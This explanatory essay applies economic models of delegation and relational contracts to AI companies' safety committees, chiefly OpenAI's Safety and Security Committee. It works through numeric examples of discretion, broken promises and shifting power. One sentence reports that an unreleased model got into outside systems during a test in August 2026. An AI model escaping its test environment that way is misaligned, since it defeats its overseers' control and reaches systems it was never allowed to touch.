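# Earned Discretion and Shifting Power in Repeated Delegation

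## Delegation, discretion and why a promise of authority can be broken

Delegation means letting someone else decide, usually because they know more about the matter. When the same two parties do this repeatedly, the one who delegates can look at how the other used the freedom and grant more or less of it the next time. Economists have studied such relationships mostly inside firms, between owners and managers or between a head office and its divisions. AI companies now face the same problem when they give a safety committee a say over the release of new models, because they must decide at each release how much to leave to the committee.

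OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has such a committee. When its board set up the Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI (2024) said the committee would make recommendations to the full board. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member but left the committee later that year. OpenAI then named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In an interview that Fortune (2025) carried, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, quotes his later testimony in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback.

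Suppose a committee like this one sets conditions for a release, and the company meets them and releases the model some weeks late. The delay may have prevented something bad or wasted a month. Nobody saw what the model would have done without the delay, and the next model is nearly ready.

### Information and bias

In economics, the principal is the party with the right to decide, and the agent is a better-informed party who may be given the decision. By convention, the principal is "she" and the agent is "he". The agent's bias is the steady difference between what he and she would choose given the same facts. His discretion is the range of decisions he can make without her overruling him.

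In a made-up example, a new model needs between 0 and 60 days of further safety work, and as far as the company's leaders can tell, every length is equally likely. The committee can find out how many days the leaders would choose if they knew the facts, but it is more cautious and always wants ten days more. If the leaders defer to it, every release comes ten days later than they would have liked. If they ignore it and always allow 30 days, they miss by 15 days on average, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. They therefore do better to defer as long as the committee's bias is less than 15 days.

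They can also defer in part by letting the committee pick any length up to 50 days, which reduces the average miss to a little over eight days. The example treats a day too few as no worse than a day too many, which is surely wrong for a dangerous model. Giving more weight to a day too few would strengthen the case for deferring.

### Formal and real authority

The person who has the right to make a decision often does not control the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) called the right to decide formal authority and effective control real authority, and attributed the gap between them to differences in who is informed. A boss who can reverse anything her subordinate proposes will still accept his proposal if she has not studied the matter and his aims are close enough to hers, because she might otherwise pick something worse. He then has real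 authority, although she keeps formal authority.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the leadership can approve or reject them. The group's advice can range from approving deployment to requesting stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Formal authority stays with the leaders, but the group's real authority depends on how often the leaders know enough, and care enough, to disagree with it.

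In Aghion and Tirole's model both sides investigate before anyone decides. Let *E* be the probability that the principal learns what the options are worth, and *e* the probability that the agent does. Her best option is worth *B* to her; when he gets his own favourite instead, she receives on average a fraction α of that. If she keeps the right to decide, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*,

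less the cost of her enquiries. If she hands him the right for good, she can expect

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

With the same effort on both sides, the second sum is smaller by *Ee*(1 − α)*B*, because she loses only when both of them know the facts and she would have overruled him.

However, effort depends on who holds the right to decide. An agent who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to find anything out. With *B* = 100 and α = 0.8, she can expect 66 if she keeps the right, she learns the facts 50% of the time and he learns them 40% of the time. If she gave up the right and their efforts stayed the same, she could expect 62. But he works harder when he knows that his choice will stand, and she investigates less. If he then learns the facts 90% of the time and she learns them 10% of the time, she can expect 73 and also saves effort on enquiries. Aghion and Tirole describe this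 as a trade of control for initiative, which can leave her better or worse off. If the agent's favourite were worth only half as much to her as her own, she would do better to keep the right.

They also list conditions that give a subordinate real authority while the boss keeps formal authority. Overload is one, since a boss with too much to supervise learns little about each thing. Urgency is another, because she will spend less time checking a project with a shorter useful life. The point about urgency does not apply well to safety work. In the model, checking takes up the boss's time, so a boss in a hurry is more likely to accept the subordinate's proposal. But a safety body may propose waiting, and a company in a hurry has a strong reason to scrutinise that proposal.

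Real authority is also difficult to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule an agent, with a correction for self-censorship, because an agent who knows that a proposal will fail may never make it. Kolter's testimony shows why the correction matters. Two requests without pushback are equally consistent with a committee whose decisions are final and with one that asks only for what the leaders would grant anyway. A delay is not by itself evidence of a disagreement either. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

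Orzach and Quist (2024) argue in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* that a boss can get more effort by intervening than by staying out of the way. Their opening example is Apple, where designers often said that Steve Jobs's constant interference motivated them. In their model, the agent looks for an idea, and the principal then finds out what it is worth to each of them. If their interests are close and the information is valuable, her scrutiny spares him from carrying out ideas that would have hurt him too, so he tries harder. A safety team might likewise work harder for a chief executive who reads its reports closely, if they want roughly the same thing.

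### Loaned, not owned

Aghion and Tirole let the principal sign away the right to decide. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that she cannot do this inside an organisation. Because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, formal authority stays at the top and any delegation is informal. They describe delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned", a phrase that Alonso and Matouschek (2004) took as a starting point in *Relational Delegation*.

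Leaders who lend authority are most tempted to take it back just after the loan has given them the information they wanted. Suppose the committee that always adds ten days asks for 25. The leaders know its habits, so they can work out that 15 days would suit them, but they know this only because they promised to go along with the request. If they break the promise and allow 15, they get the release they wanted. At the next release, the committee expects the cut and asks for 35, or for 60, and the leaders can no longer work out from its request how many days would suit them.

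The value of all the later releases may keep the leaders from breaking their word. Their promise is a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that lasts only because both sides want the relationship to continue. Whether it lasts depends on how much the parties care about the future, which economists express as a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that someone gives to the next period relative to this one. By breaking their word, the leaders save ten days now. If the committee then never tells them anything useful again, they miss by 15 days on average instead of ten, and so lose five days on every later release. At a discount factor of 0.9, those losses are equivalent to losing 45 days now, so the leaders keep the promise. At 0.5 the equivalent loss is only five days, so they break it. The gain and the losses are equal at a discount factor of two thirds.

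Leaders can have a low discount factor because they are impatient, because they doubt that the committee will still exist in a year, or because they believe that the next model will decide the race with their rivals.

Breaking a promise can hurt the principal in other ways. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent act without asking. She can stop him afterwards but loses something by doing so, so she intervenes only when much is at stake. They also sketch how a patient principal with many agents might build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Nobody would believe this of a principal who dealt with an agent only once.

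### Why nobody pays for the decision

Most of these models rule out the obvious alternative of paying the agent for good decisions. Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent dislikes income risk so much that a bonus would not motivate him, or that nobody can write the principal's benefit into a contract. When they relax the assumption, a bonus for profitable projects gives the agent more real authority, because he investigates more and the principal checks less. Alonso and Matouschek state that such payments are difficult or impossible in many settings.

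Ruling out payments looks reasonable for a safety body. A bonus for each approval or delay would encourage more of whichever was rewarded, and paying members for having been right would require the company to measure harm that did not occur. Without payments, the principal can motivate the agent only by offering or withholding more say in later decisions. This works only if the agent wants that say for its own sake, as people who join a safety committee presumably do. *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) studies how an agent earns, keeps and loses power when the reward is future say.

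### Why authority changes

A safety committee's say over releases may grow or shrink because the principal, here the leaders, learns more about the committee. The leaders were unsure at first how good its judgment was or how cautious its members were, and after watching a few decisions, they trust it more than they did, or less.

Or the leaders may be keeping a promise. They may have known all along what the committee was like, but led it to expect more say if it used its freedom with restraint and less if it did not. This differs from learning when the committee insists on a delay that was too long, for reasons everyone understands. Leaders who only want to learn what the committee is like would leave its powers alone, because they have discovered nothing new, but leaders who threatened to cut its powers have to do so anyway, or the threat will not restrain anyone next time.

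Some changes are set by a timetable or by law. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general required a second such director within a year. That deadline did not depend on how well the committee had judged.

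A crisis or a bargain can also force the change. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions as conditions of the restructuring, including the committee's power to require safeguards and to halt a release. Kolter told The Associated Press, in the interview that Fortune carried, that the agreements largely confirmed what the committee could already do. In August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

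Only learning and promise-keeping produce earned discretion, because only then does the change depend on how the agent used the freedom he had. A rough check is whether the body's powers would have changed in the same way if it had decided differently. Crises make this harder to judge, since an accident that forces leaders to act may also teach them something about the people who approved the test. The check still helps in some cases, such as that of OpenAI's committee, which was less than a year old when it gained its authority to delay releases and had hardly any record to be rewarded for.

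### Who is principal and who is agent

In an AI company, the principal is the leadership, which can release a model or hold it back, and the agent is the safety body. The safety body is usually biased towards caution. In the standard picture, a manager wants to spend more than the owners would like, but the reasoning adapts easily to a bias in the opposite direction. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives an idea of the gap between the leadership and the safety body. On joining the Safety and Security Committee, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

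The assumption that the agent is better informed fits the Safety Advisory Group, whose members work inside the company, better than it fits the board committee, whose part-time members get their briefings on safety evaluations from the company's leadership. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own oversight staff. Such a committee could have the right to stop a release and still end up approving whatever the leaders propose.

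The committee's formal position is also unusual because it belongs to the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee is supposed to have a contractual right of approval over safety matters, though OpenAI has not published the wording. To the extent that right is real, the committee owns some of its authority instead of holding it on loan from the company, so the company cannot take that part back.

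The roles are reversed when a regulator leaves decisions to the firm it oversees. The regulator is then the principal, and the firm is the agent, who knows more and probably wants to move faster. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, its own account of how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The company wrote the rules, and under the California law it faces penalties for breaking them. Not For Private Gain considers the new document a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, in part because OpenAI's commitment to work with outside parties on evaluations has become a statement that it "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI answers that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices beyond what the law requires.

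## How repetition makes a promise of discretion credible

Leaders will keep a promise to follow their safety committee's advice only if they would lose more at later releases by breaking it than they would gain at this one. In *Relational Delegation* (2007), Alonso and Matouschek worked out how much discretion such a promise can support and what form that discretion should take.

### The set-up

In the model, a principal who lives forever meets a new agent in every period. The agent observes the state of the world, a number θ between 0 and 1 that sums up the facts, and recommends a decision. The principal is then free to choose any decision *y*. She wants *y* to equal θ, while the agent wants it to equal θ + *b*, where his bias *b* is the same in every state and for every agent. Each one's loss is the squared distance between *y* and the decision they want, which is (*y* − θ)² for her and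 (*y* − θ − *b*)² for him. Each period's state is independent of the earlier ones, and everyone learns it after the decision.

Alonso and Matouschek were thinking of investment budgets, but a committee that wants a longer delay than the leaders do has the same kind of bias. If the maximum delay is 60 days and we scale it to 1, a bias of 0.1 is six days.

Each agent cares only about his own period, while the principal cares about every period and has discount factor δ. Nobody pays for recommendations. If the principal can offer a wage before the agent learns anything, delegation becomes somewhat more attractive, but the nature of the results does not change.

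### One meeting

If the two met only once, the principal would use whatever she learned to get her own way, and the agent would exaggerate, as the committee does in the earlier example once the leaders have broken their promise. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the agent can then convey only which of several ranges the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

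Suppose every state is equally likely and the bias is 0.1. In the most informative outcome, the agent reports only whether the state is below or above 0.3, and the principal chooses 0.15 or 0.65. An agent who sees a state of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he has no reason to lie. The principal's average loss is 0.0308, compared with 0.0833 if she ignored him. With a bias of 0.2, the dividing line drops to 0.1 and her loss rises to 0.0608. With a bias of 0.25 or more, he cannot tell her anything she would believe.

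A better channel between them would help a little. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that some random error in transmission can leave the principal better off, and that the right amount of error achieves as much as any mediator who only passes on messages. They also report other economists' result that she does better still if she can bind herself to an arbitrator's decision. So she mainly lacks the ability to commit herself, which repetition can partly supply.

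### The price of a broken promise

The principal's promise is a rule for turning the agent's recommendations into decisions. Suppose she has promised to approve whatever he asks for, his bias is 0.1, and he asks for 0.6. If she keeps her word, she loses 0.01, the square of the bias. If she breaks it by choosing 0.5 instead, she loses nothing in that period, because she can infer from his request that the state is 0.5.

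After a breach, later agents stop trusting her. Alonso and Matouschek assume that the relationship then falls back for good to the best outcome of the one-shot game. Write *g* for the amount by which the promise improves her average payoff per period over that outcome. She keeps her word if, for every recommendation she might receive,

(promised decision − the decision she would now prefer)² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × *g*.

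The factor δ/(1 − δ) converts a gain in every later period into its value today. It is 9 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 at 0.5. The square root of the right-hand side is her relational capital, the farthest she can credibly move from her own preferred decision.

Later agents can detect a breach without knowing the true state, because they only need to see what their predecessors recommended and what the principal did. This matters for AI releases, where nobody may ever find out how much delay was right. New members of OpenAI's committee could learn from its files whether the leaders had followed earlier advice, but outsiders without access to them could not.

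### Freedom up to a ceiling

When relational capital is at least as large as the bias, the best promise is often threshold delegation, in which the principal lets the agent choose any decision up to a ceiling. The agent gets exactly what he wants when the state is below a threshold, and above it the decision is the same whatever he says.

If all states are equally likely, the threshold is 1 − 2*b* and the ceiling is 1 − *b*. Her average loss is then *b*² − 4*b*³/3. With a bias of 0.1 this is 0.0087, so the promise is worth 0.0222 a period to her, while breaking it never gains her more than 0.01 in a period. She can therefore keep it if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 0.45, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.31.

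| Bias | Agent has his way up to state | Ceiling | Her loss under the promise | Her loss in the one-shot game | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0308 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.0608 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 | 0.95 |

The principal gives the agent everything he wants in low states and nothing in high ones because an agent who gets what he wants in a low state has no reason to pretend that the state is higher. For example, with a bias of 0.1, the only decisions in the one-shot outcome are 0.15 and 0.65. If the principal instead lets the agent choose anything up to 0.65, the decision always misses her ideal by 0.1 when the state is below 0.55. That is worse for her than the one-shot outcome in most states below 0.3, but between 0.3 and 0.55 the one-shot decision was 0.65, which missed by up to 0.35. Overall, her loss falls from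 0.0308 to 0.0201.

At the top of the scale, the agent cannot claim a higher state, so a concession there achieves nothing. Without a ceiling, he would sometimes choose more than 1, which is more than the principal could want in any state. She therefore sets the ceiling at the decision she would make if she knew only that the state was above the threshold. With a bias of 0.1, the threshold is 0.8. States above it average 0.9, so the ceiling is 0.9. When the agent asks for this maximum, she is not tempted to break her promise to grant it.

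Alonso and Matouschek conclude that a principal who keeps the right to decide should never promise complete freedom. With a bias of 0.2, she would lose 0.04 a period under complete freedom, compared with 0.0293 under the ceiling. The promise would also be harder to make credible, because she would be just as tempted to break it and would have less to lose by doing so. The lowest discount factor at which the promise is credible would rise from 0.56 to 0.66.

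### When she should not ask at all

Whether the ceiling is best depends on *b* and on how likely different states are. Let *F*(θ) be the probability that the state is below θ, and *f*(θ) the density, which measures how likely states near θ are. For a principal with enough relational capital, threshold delegation is optimal if *F*(θ) + *b*·*f*(θ) rises throughout the scale. If it falls throughout, centralization is optimal, meaning she ignores the agent and always makes the decision that is best on average.

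Suppose the principal removes some of the agent's options, so that over a short range of states he can choose only the two decisions he would have made at its ends. In the lower half of the range he chooses the lower decision, which is closer to her preference than his free choice would have been. In the upper half he chooses the higher one, which is further from her preference. Because her loss is the square of the distance from her preference, it rises more in the upper half than it falls in the lower half, so she should leave him free if both halves are equally likely. If low states are much more common than high ones, she gains by removing the options in between, and the same reasoning eventually leaves him only one.

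Alonso and Matouschek illustrate this with an exponential distribution, in which low states are the most common and higher ones are steadily rarer. The answer depends on whether the bias is larger than the scale of the distribution, which is roughly the average state if very high states are rare. Suppose that new models typically need five days of extra safety work and seldom need 30, and that the committee always asks for ten days too many. The leaders would do best to allow about five days every time without consulting the committee. If the scale were 20 days, they should let the committee decide up to a ceiling.

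For a small enough bias, the ceiling is best under any smooth distribution. The promise is also easy to keep, because as the bias shrinks, the temptation to break it falls faster than the value of the relationship. Halving the bias cuts the temptation to a quarter.

### A short menu for a principal with little to lose

A principal whose relational capital is smaller than the bias cannot credibly promise threshold delegation. If the agent revealed the exact state, he would expect a decision *b* higher than the one she prefers, and he could not trust her to grant it. He therefore tells her only a range that contains the state, as in the one-shot game, and she offers him a menu of separate options. Alonso and Matouschek compare this to a dean who lets a department make two junior job offers or one senior offer, but not three junior offers, even in a year with excellent junior candidates.

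Even a little relational capital improves the menu. With a bias of 0.1 and relational capital of 0.04, the principal can offer three options, at about 0.09, 0.30 and 0.75, instead of the two in the one-shot game. Each is 0.04 above what she would choose given what the agent has told her. The agent reveals as much as one with a bias of 0.06 would in a single meeting, and the principal's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0205. A discount factor of about 0.13 is enough to make her promise credible.

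One prediction is that investments cluster at a few sizes in firms whose top managers discount the future heavily, for instance because they change jobs often. Limiting a safety committee to approving or blocking a release could likewise be a sign that its leaders cannot credibly promise more discretion. But this limit is weak evidence by itself, because some safety tests produce only a pass or a fail.

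A principal can also shorten the menu by binding herself in advance. In *Optimal limited authority for principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) studied a principal who can credibly rule out some decisions beforehand but remains free to choose among the rest. Their example is university tenure, where the university commits to either promoting or dismissing a candidate but not to following the department's advice. With a bias of 0.1 and all states equally likely, ruling out every decision except 0.26 and 0.74 would reduce the one-shot loss from 0.0308 to about 0.0257, without requiring a repeated relationship. Kolotilin and colleagues found that the principal may prefer fewer options than she could credibly keep, because options close together give her more reason to switch from the recommended one to its neighbour.

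More drastically, the principal can transfer the right to decide to the agent, if the law and the organisation's structure allow it. With a bias of 0.1, she would then lose 0.01 a period, about half her loss under the three-option menu. This is still worse than threshold delegation, so she should give the right away only if she cannot promise enough by other means. The contractual right of approval held by OpenAI's nonprofit committee may be an example. By this reasoning, such a right becomes more valuable, even to the leaders themselves, as their promises become less credible.

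### A cautious agent

Alonso and Matouschek analyse an agent who wants more than the principal. The version below adapts their model to an agent who wants less. Let *y* be the share of customers who get a new model at launch, and θ the share that the leaders would choose if they knew the risks. A cautious committee wants θ − *b*. Reversing the bias turns the ceiling on the agent's choice into a floor, and the committee may choose any share at or above it. The condition on the distribution also changes, so that *F*(θ) − *b*·*f*(θ) must now increase with θ.

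If the bias is 0.1 and all states are equally likely, the floor is 10% of customers. The committee gets the share it prefers whenever the leaders, knowing the facts, would launch to at least 20%. In all more serious cases, the model goes to 10% of customers whatever the committee says, even if the leaders would choose not to launch at all if they knew the facts. The leaders accept this because they cannot distinguish real alarm from habitual caution.

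A safety body would thus lose its say in the very cases it exists for. This result depends heavily on assuming that launching too widely is no worse than launching too narrowly by the same amount. If launching too widely could be disastrous, leaders who knew only that the case was grave would choose a smaller share, and the floor would drop, perhaps to zero. Leaders could also investigate grave warnings themselves, which the model does not allow.

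The same limit is a ceiling when the decision is a number of days. A committee that always wants ten days too many, on a scale of 60, should be free to choose any number up to 50, the limit used in the earlier example.

### Few releases left, or one that matters most

The promise depends on future releases, and the leaders of an AI company may not expect many. Suppose that everyone knows which release will be the last. The leaders have no reason to keep their word at that release, so the committee tells them only as much as it would in a one-shot game. Breaking the promise at the release before cannot make the last one any worse, so they have no reason to keep it then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier release, so the promise is never credible.

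This unravelling depends on a breach leading back to the best one-shot outcome. If committees responded to a breach by telling the leaders nothing useful, the last release would still be worth protecting, and a promise could hold until shortly before the end. That works only if the bias is small enough for the leaders to believe some of what the committee tells them in a single meeting.

Leaders seldom know which release is the last. If another follows with probability *p*, they should multiply their discount factor by *p*. A leader with a discount factor of 0.9 can then keep the full promise if *p* is at least about 0.35 for a committee with a bias of 0.1, or about 0.62 for one with a bias of 0.2. A modest chance of another release is therefore enough when the committee's preferences are close to the leader's.

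A single release that matters far more than later ones poses a different threat, because it increases the temptation to break the promise without changing the value of the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a bias of 0.1, the promise survives until that release matters about 20 times as much as each later one. With a bias of 0.2, the limit is about seven times. If the release mattered 100 times as much, leaders facing the less biased committee would have relational capital of only about 0.045 and could offer little more than the three-option menu. The committee would expect this and stop giving precise advice, so the leaders would be least informed at the most important release.

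Steadily rising stakes do not have this effect. If every release matters 20% more than the one before, leaders with a discount factor of 0.5 behave as though it were 0.6, which is enough for a bias of 0.2. The danger comes from believing that the next model will settle the race and little will matter afterwards.

The committee may not know whether the leaders believe this. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, Halac (2012) studied a principal who privately knows how much she would gain by walking away. Her model concerns bonuses for effort, but the same difficulty applies to promises of discretion. A principal who means to stay cannot prove it by making a generous promise, because one who means to leave would make the same promise and break it. If the agent thinks the principal is likely enough to be committed, both kinds offer strong incentives, and the uncommitted one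 eventually reneges. Otherwise both offer weak incentives. Halac's examples of broken promises include IBM, which in the 1990s dropped its unwritten policy of no layoffs. Eastman Kodak had to replace trust with a formal severance plan when its workers began to fear a takeover.

Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, reached a bleaker result for a contract that the parties make only once. In Li's main example, a borrower who defaults loses her assets to the lender, so one with few assets cannot credibly promise much interest. A borrower with assets of 0.75 could promise 50%, and one with 0.24 could promise 20%. If the lender cannot tell them apart, both offer 20%. Disclosure helps only if it rules out the worst case. Li suggests that private information matters more in models like Halac's because the relationship continues, or because outcomes are selected differently in those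 models. If leaders think only the next release counts, their committee is closer to Li's lender, and assurances that the leaders are probably sincere would not help.

### Nothing for the agent to earn

The best promise in Alonso and Matouschek's model is stationary: the principal offers every agent the same terms for as long as she keeps her word. If she planned to give the next agent less freedom after certain recommendations, today's agent would not care, because he will be gone, and she would lose part of what the next agent could have told her. An agent's ceiling therefore does not depend on how his predecessor's choice turned out or whether his predecessor showed restraint.

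A rough test of whether discretion is earned is whether the body's powers would have changed if it had decided differently. None of this discretion passes that test, because the record that matters is the principal's record of keeping her word. Discretion can still change if the bias, the discount factor or the distribution of states changes. For example, a committee that has judged every case well might still lose influence if its leaders care less about later releases as competition intensifies.

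Alonso and Matouschek also sketch the reverse case, in which one agent outlasts many principals, as British civil servants outlast governments. If the agent is patient enough, he tells each principal the whole truth and lets her decide, because he would lose more from being disbelieved than he could gain by slanting his advice. A permanent committee serving a succession of chief executives might likewise become highly trusted and still have no discretion.

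The terms can stay the same even if both sides remain. In *Relational Communication*, Kolotilin and Li (2019) let a lasting adviser and a lasting decision-maker pay each other voluntarily. The adviser can then always make his information believable by attaching money to it, however impatient the two are. Stopping the decision-maker from using the information against him remains difficult, so the adviser sometimes withholds it when their interests conflict most. The best arrangement can again be stationary, because the two can reward and punish each other through payments. If the agent stays and nobody can pay him, the principal can reward him only with future freedom, so it can make sense to let that freedom depend on what he has done.

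## How power is earned, lost and made permanent

Li and colleagues worked out how a principal should ration future freedom to a permanent agent whom nobody pays for his decisions. Under the best arrangement for the principal, the agent starts with considerable freedom, and every choice he makes raises or lowers his standing. Eventually, depending largely on luck, he permanently gets his own way or loses much of his say.

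### Betrayal or bad luck

In each period, the principal and the agent carry out one project. The agent always has a favourite, which pays him *B* and the principal a smaller amount, *b*. With probability *p* there is also a project that pays her *B* and him *b*, but only he can see whether it exists. A default project is always available and pays neither of them anything. The agent recommends a project and the principal decides which to pursue, but the project fails unless both help carry it out.

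When he recommends his own favourite, she cannot tell whether he had nothing better for her or kept quiet about it.

A safety committee can put its company's leaders in the same position. Suppose the leaders most want to release each new model on time, with safeguards that the committee accepts, while the committee would prefer a long delay to study the model. Adequate safeguards can only sometimes be ready by the planned date, and only the committee has the expertise to find out whether they can. The default is to drop the model, which both sides consider a waste. If the committee often reports that it found no safe way to release on time, the leaders can't tell whether it looked for one.

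### Four regimes

Suppose a safe release on time is possible for 40% of models, *B* is 2 and *b* is 1. Li, Matouschek and Powell prove in their *Online Appendix* that the principal needs only four regimes, or ways of dividing the decision.

| Regime | What the committee recommends | Leaders' average payoff | Committee's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative empowerment | On-time release if it is safe, otherwise delay | 1.4 | 1.6 |
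| Unrestricted empowerment | Always delay | 1 | 2 |
| Restricted empowerment | On-time release if it is safe, otherwise drop the model | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Centralization | Always drop the model | 0 | 0 |

The leaders do best under cooperative empowerment, because the committee then uses what it knows on their behalf. But the committee gets 2 from a delay and only 1 from an on-time release, so it always has a reason to report that no safe release was possible. Under restricted empowerment it no longer has that reason, because the leaders stop granting delays. The committee can still clear a model, but the company drops every model the committee does not clear.

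### Promised value

To keep the committee honest under cooperative empowerment, the leaders need to keep track of only one number. This is the promised value *u*, the average payoff per release that the committee can expect from now on if the leaders keep their word. It consists of what the committee gets at this release and what it can expect afterwards:

*u* = (1 − δ) × payoff now + δ × promised value from the next release on.

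Here δ is the discount factor, which both sides share. Rearranging the equation gives the new promised value after each choice. If the committee clears an on-time release, its promised value becomes

(*u* − (1 − δ)*b*)/δ,

and if it asks for a delay, it becomes

(*u* − (1 − δ)*B*)/δ.

With a discount factor of 0.9, these are (*u* − 0.1)/0.9 and (*u* − 0.2)/0.9. The first is higher by about 0.11, just enough to keep the committee honest. If the committee concealed a safe release, it would gain 0.1 now, as an average per release, and lose 0.9 × 0.11, or 0.1, later. The leaders could widen the gap, but larger swings would bring them sooner to the regimes that are worse for them.

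With these numbers, cooperative empowerment continues while the promised value is between 1 and 1.9. Suppose it starts at 1.6. Four on-time releases in a row raise it to 1.67, 1.74, 1.82 and then 1.91, just above the range. Delays lower it in smaller steps at first, to 1.56 after one and 1.45 after three, and the ninth in a row brings it below 1.

A committee that keeps to the understanding clears 40% of models on time. When its promised value is 1.6, the rises and falls in that value cancel out on average. But once chance moves the value above or below 1.6, its distance from 1.6 grows by a ninth per release on average.

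The value the leaders have promised the committee behaves like a debt at 11% interest. If they have promised an average of 1.8 per release, cooperation gives the committee only 1.6, and the shortfall accumulates with interest until the leaders can keep their promise only by giving the committee complete control. If they have promised only 1.4, the committee still gets 1.6 for now, so less and less remains for later.

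Early choices count for more than late ones because their effects have longer to grow. A committee that starts with a promised value of 1.6, clears three models on time and then delays three ends at 1.76. If the three delays come first, it ends at 1.62. The first decision affects where the relationship ends up nearly three times as much as the eleventh.

### The lottery between regimes

No regime permanently gives the committee a payoff of exactly 1.91 per release. Unrestricted empowerment gives it 2, and cooperative empowerment is the best way to deliver a promised payoff only up to 1.9. Li and colleagues therefore use a lottery whose result both sides can see. After the fourth on-time release, the committee has a 14% chance of moving to unrestricted empowerment and otherwise returns to 1.9, so its average payoff equals what the leaders promised. A committee at 1.9 needs only one more on-time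 release to reach 2, and from then on it can delay every model.

At the lower end, the lottery is between cooperation at a promised value of 1 and restricted empowerment at 0.4. After nine delays in a row the promised value is 0.97, so the risk of immediate restriction is only about 5%. However, a committee whose promised value has dropped to 1 cannot raise it again, because an on-time release gives the committee 1, which is all that the leaders promised. Each delay carries a risk of about 19% that the leaders will restrict it permanently. Since 60% of models call for a delay even from an honest committee, permanent restriction takes nine more releases on average.

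The lottery mainly simplifies the math, and companies don't make decisions about their safety committees this way. Its one realistic feature is that neither side knows in advance which decision will shift the balance of power.

The leaders also choose the starting promised value. With these numbers, the best start for them is about 1.55, a little lower than in the example. A higher start commits them to more concessions later, and a lower one makes restriction more likely. Raising the promised value by 0.1 gains them 0.05 near the bottom of the range and loses them about 0.1 near the top. The best start balances this gain and loss by making restriction twice as likely as control. About two in three committees therefore end up restricted and the rest end up in control, although all of them behaved the same way. Reaching either end usually takes more than ten releases.

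In this example, no committee loses all its power. Li and colleagues show that centralization never occurs if *B*/*b* is less than (1 − δ*p*)/(1 − δ), which is 6.4 here. The leaders would have to be much less patient for centralization to occur. At a discount factor of 0.35, a single delay always lowers the promised value below 0.4, and the lottery is then between restricted empowerment and centralization.

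### Late rewards that never end

The leaders get 1.4 per release while cooperation lasts and either 1 or 0.8 afterwards, so they want it to last as long as possible. *The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014), an early draft of the article, explains why they can postpone its end. Either rewarding or punishing the committee leaves the leaders worse off. But a future reward can also serve as a threat, because the leaders can withdraw it if the committee delays a release. They can likewise withdraw a future punishment after an on-time release. These adjustments motivate the committee without reducing the leaders' payoff at the time. Once the leaders have handed over control or taken it away, they can no longer make such adjustments.

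A company that wants to reward its committee does better to add to the control it has already promised for later than to give the committee a free hand for one release and then return to normal. Once it has promised too much to defer any longer, only permanent control is a large enough reward. Li and colleagues contrast this with Green and Porter's well-known 1984 model, in which the parties alternate between rewards and punishments. In Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power in an Organization* (2017), Michael Powell, one of Li's co-authors, advises managers to "backload" both rewards and punishments.

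Other models without payments have the same tendency. In *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2015) found that efficiency declines over time and that the agent can end up at either extreme.

The committee's discretion can grow while the leaders' reasons to trust it shrink. Under cooperative empowerment, the leaders can rely on the committee to clear a model whenever that is safe. Once it has complete control, it delays every model, and the leaders allow this because of what it did years earlier. Li and colleagues point out that this contradicts the natural idea that trust and discretion increase together. A safety body's wide powers would also be poor evidence of how it uses them now.

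"Decline" here means a fall in the leaders' payoff. If the longer delays would benefit the public, a committee with permanent control might serve the public well even while disappointing the company. The model doesn't include a payoff for the public, so its results don't show whether this is the case.

### Punishing an honest committee

Two thirds of the committees in the example end up restricted without having done anything wrong. Everyone understands the arrangement and the committee has no reason to break it, so the leaders can work out that every delay it asked for was necessary. They still lower its promised value, because a committee that could delay without consequences would do so every time.

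Leaders who were only learning about the committee would have no reason to react like this. An explanation from the committee would not help unless the leaders could check it. In practice, leaders probably both learn about the committee and keep promises, so a committee that has just lost a power would find it hard to know why.

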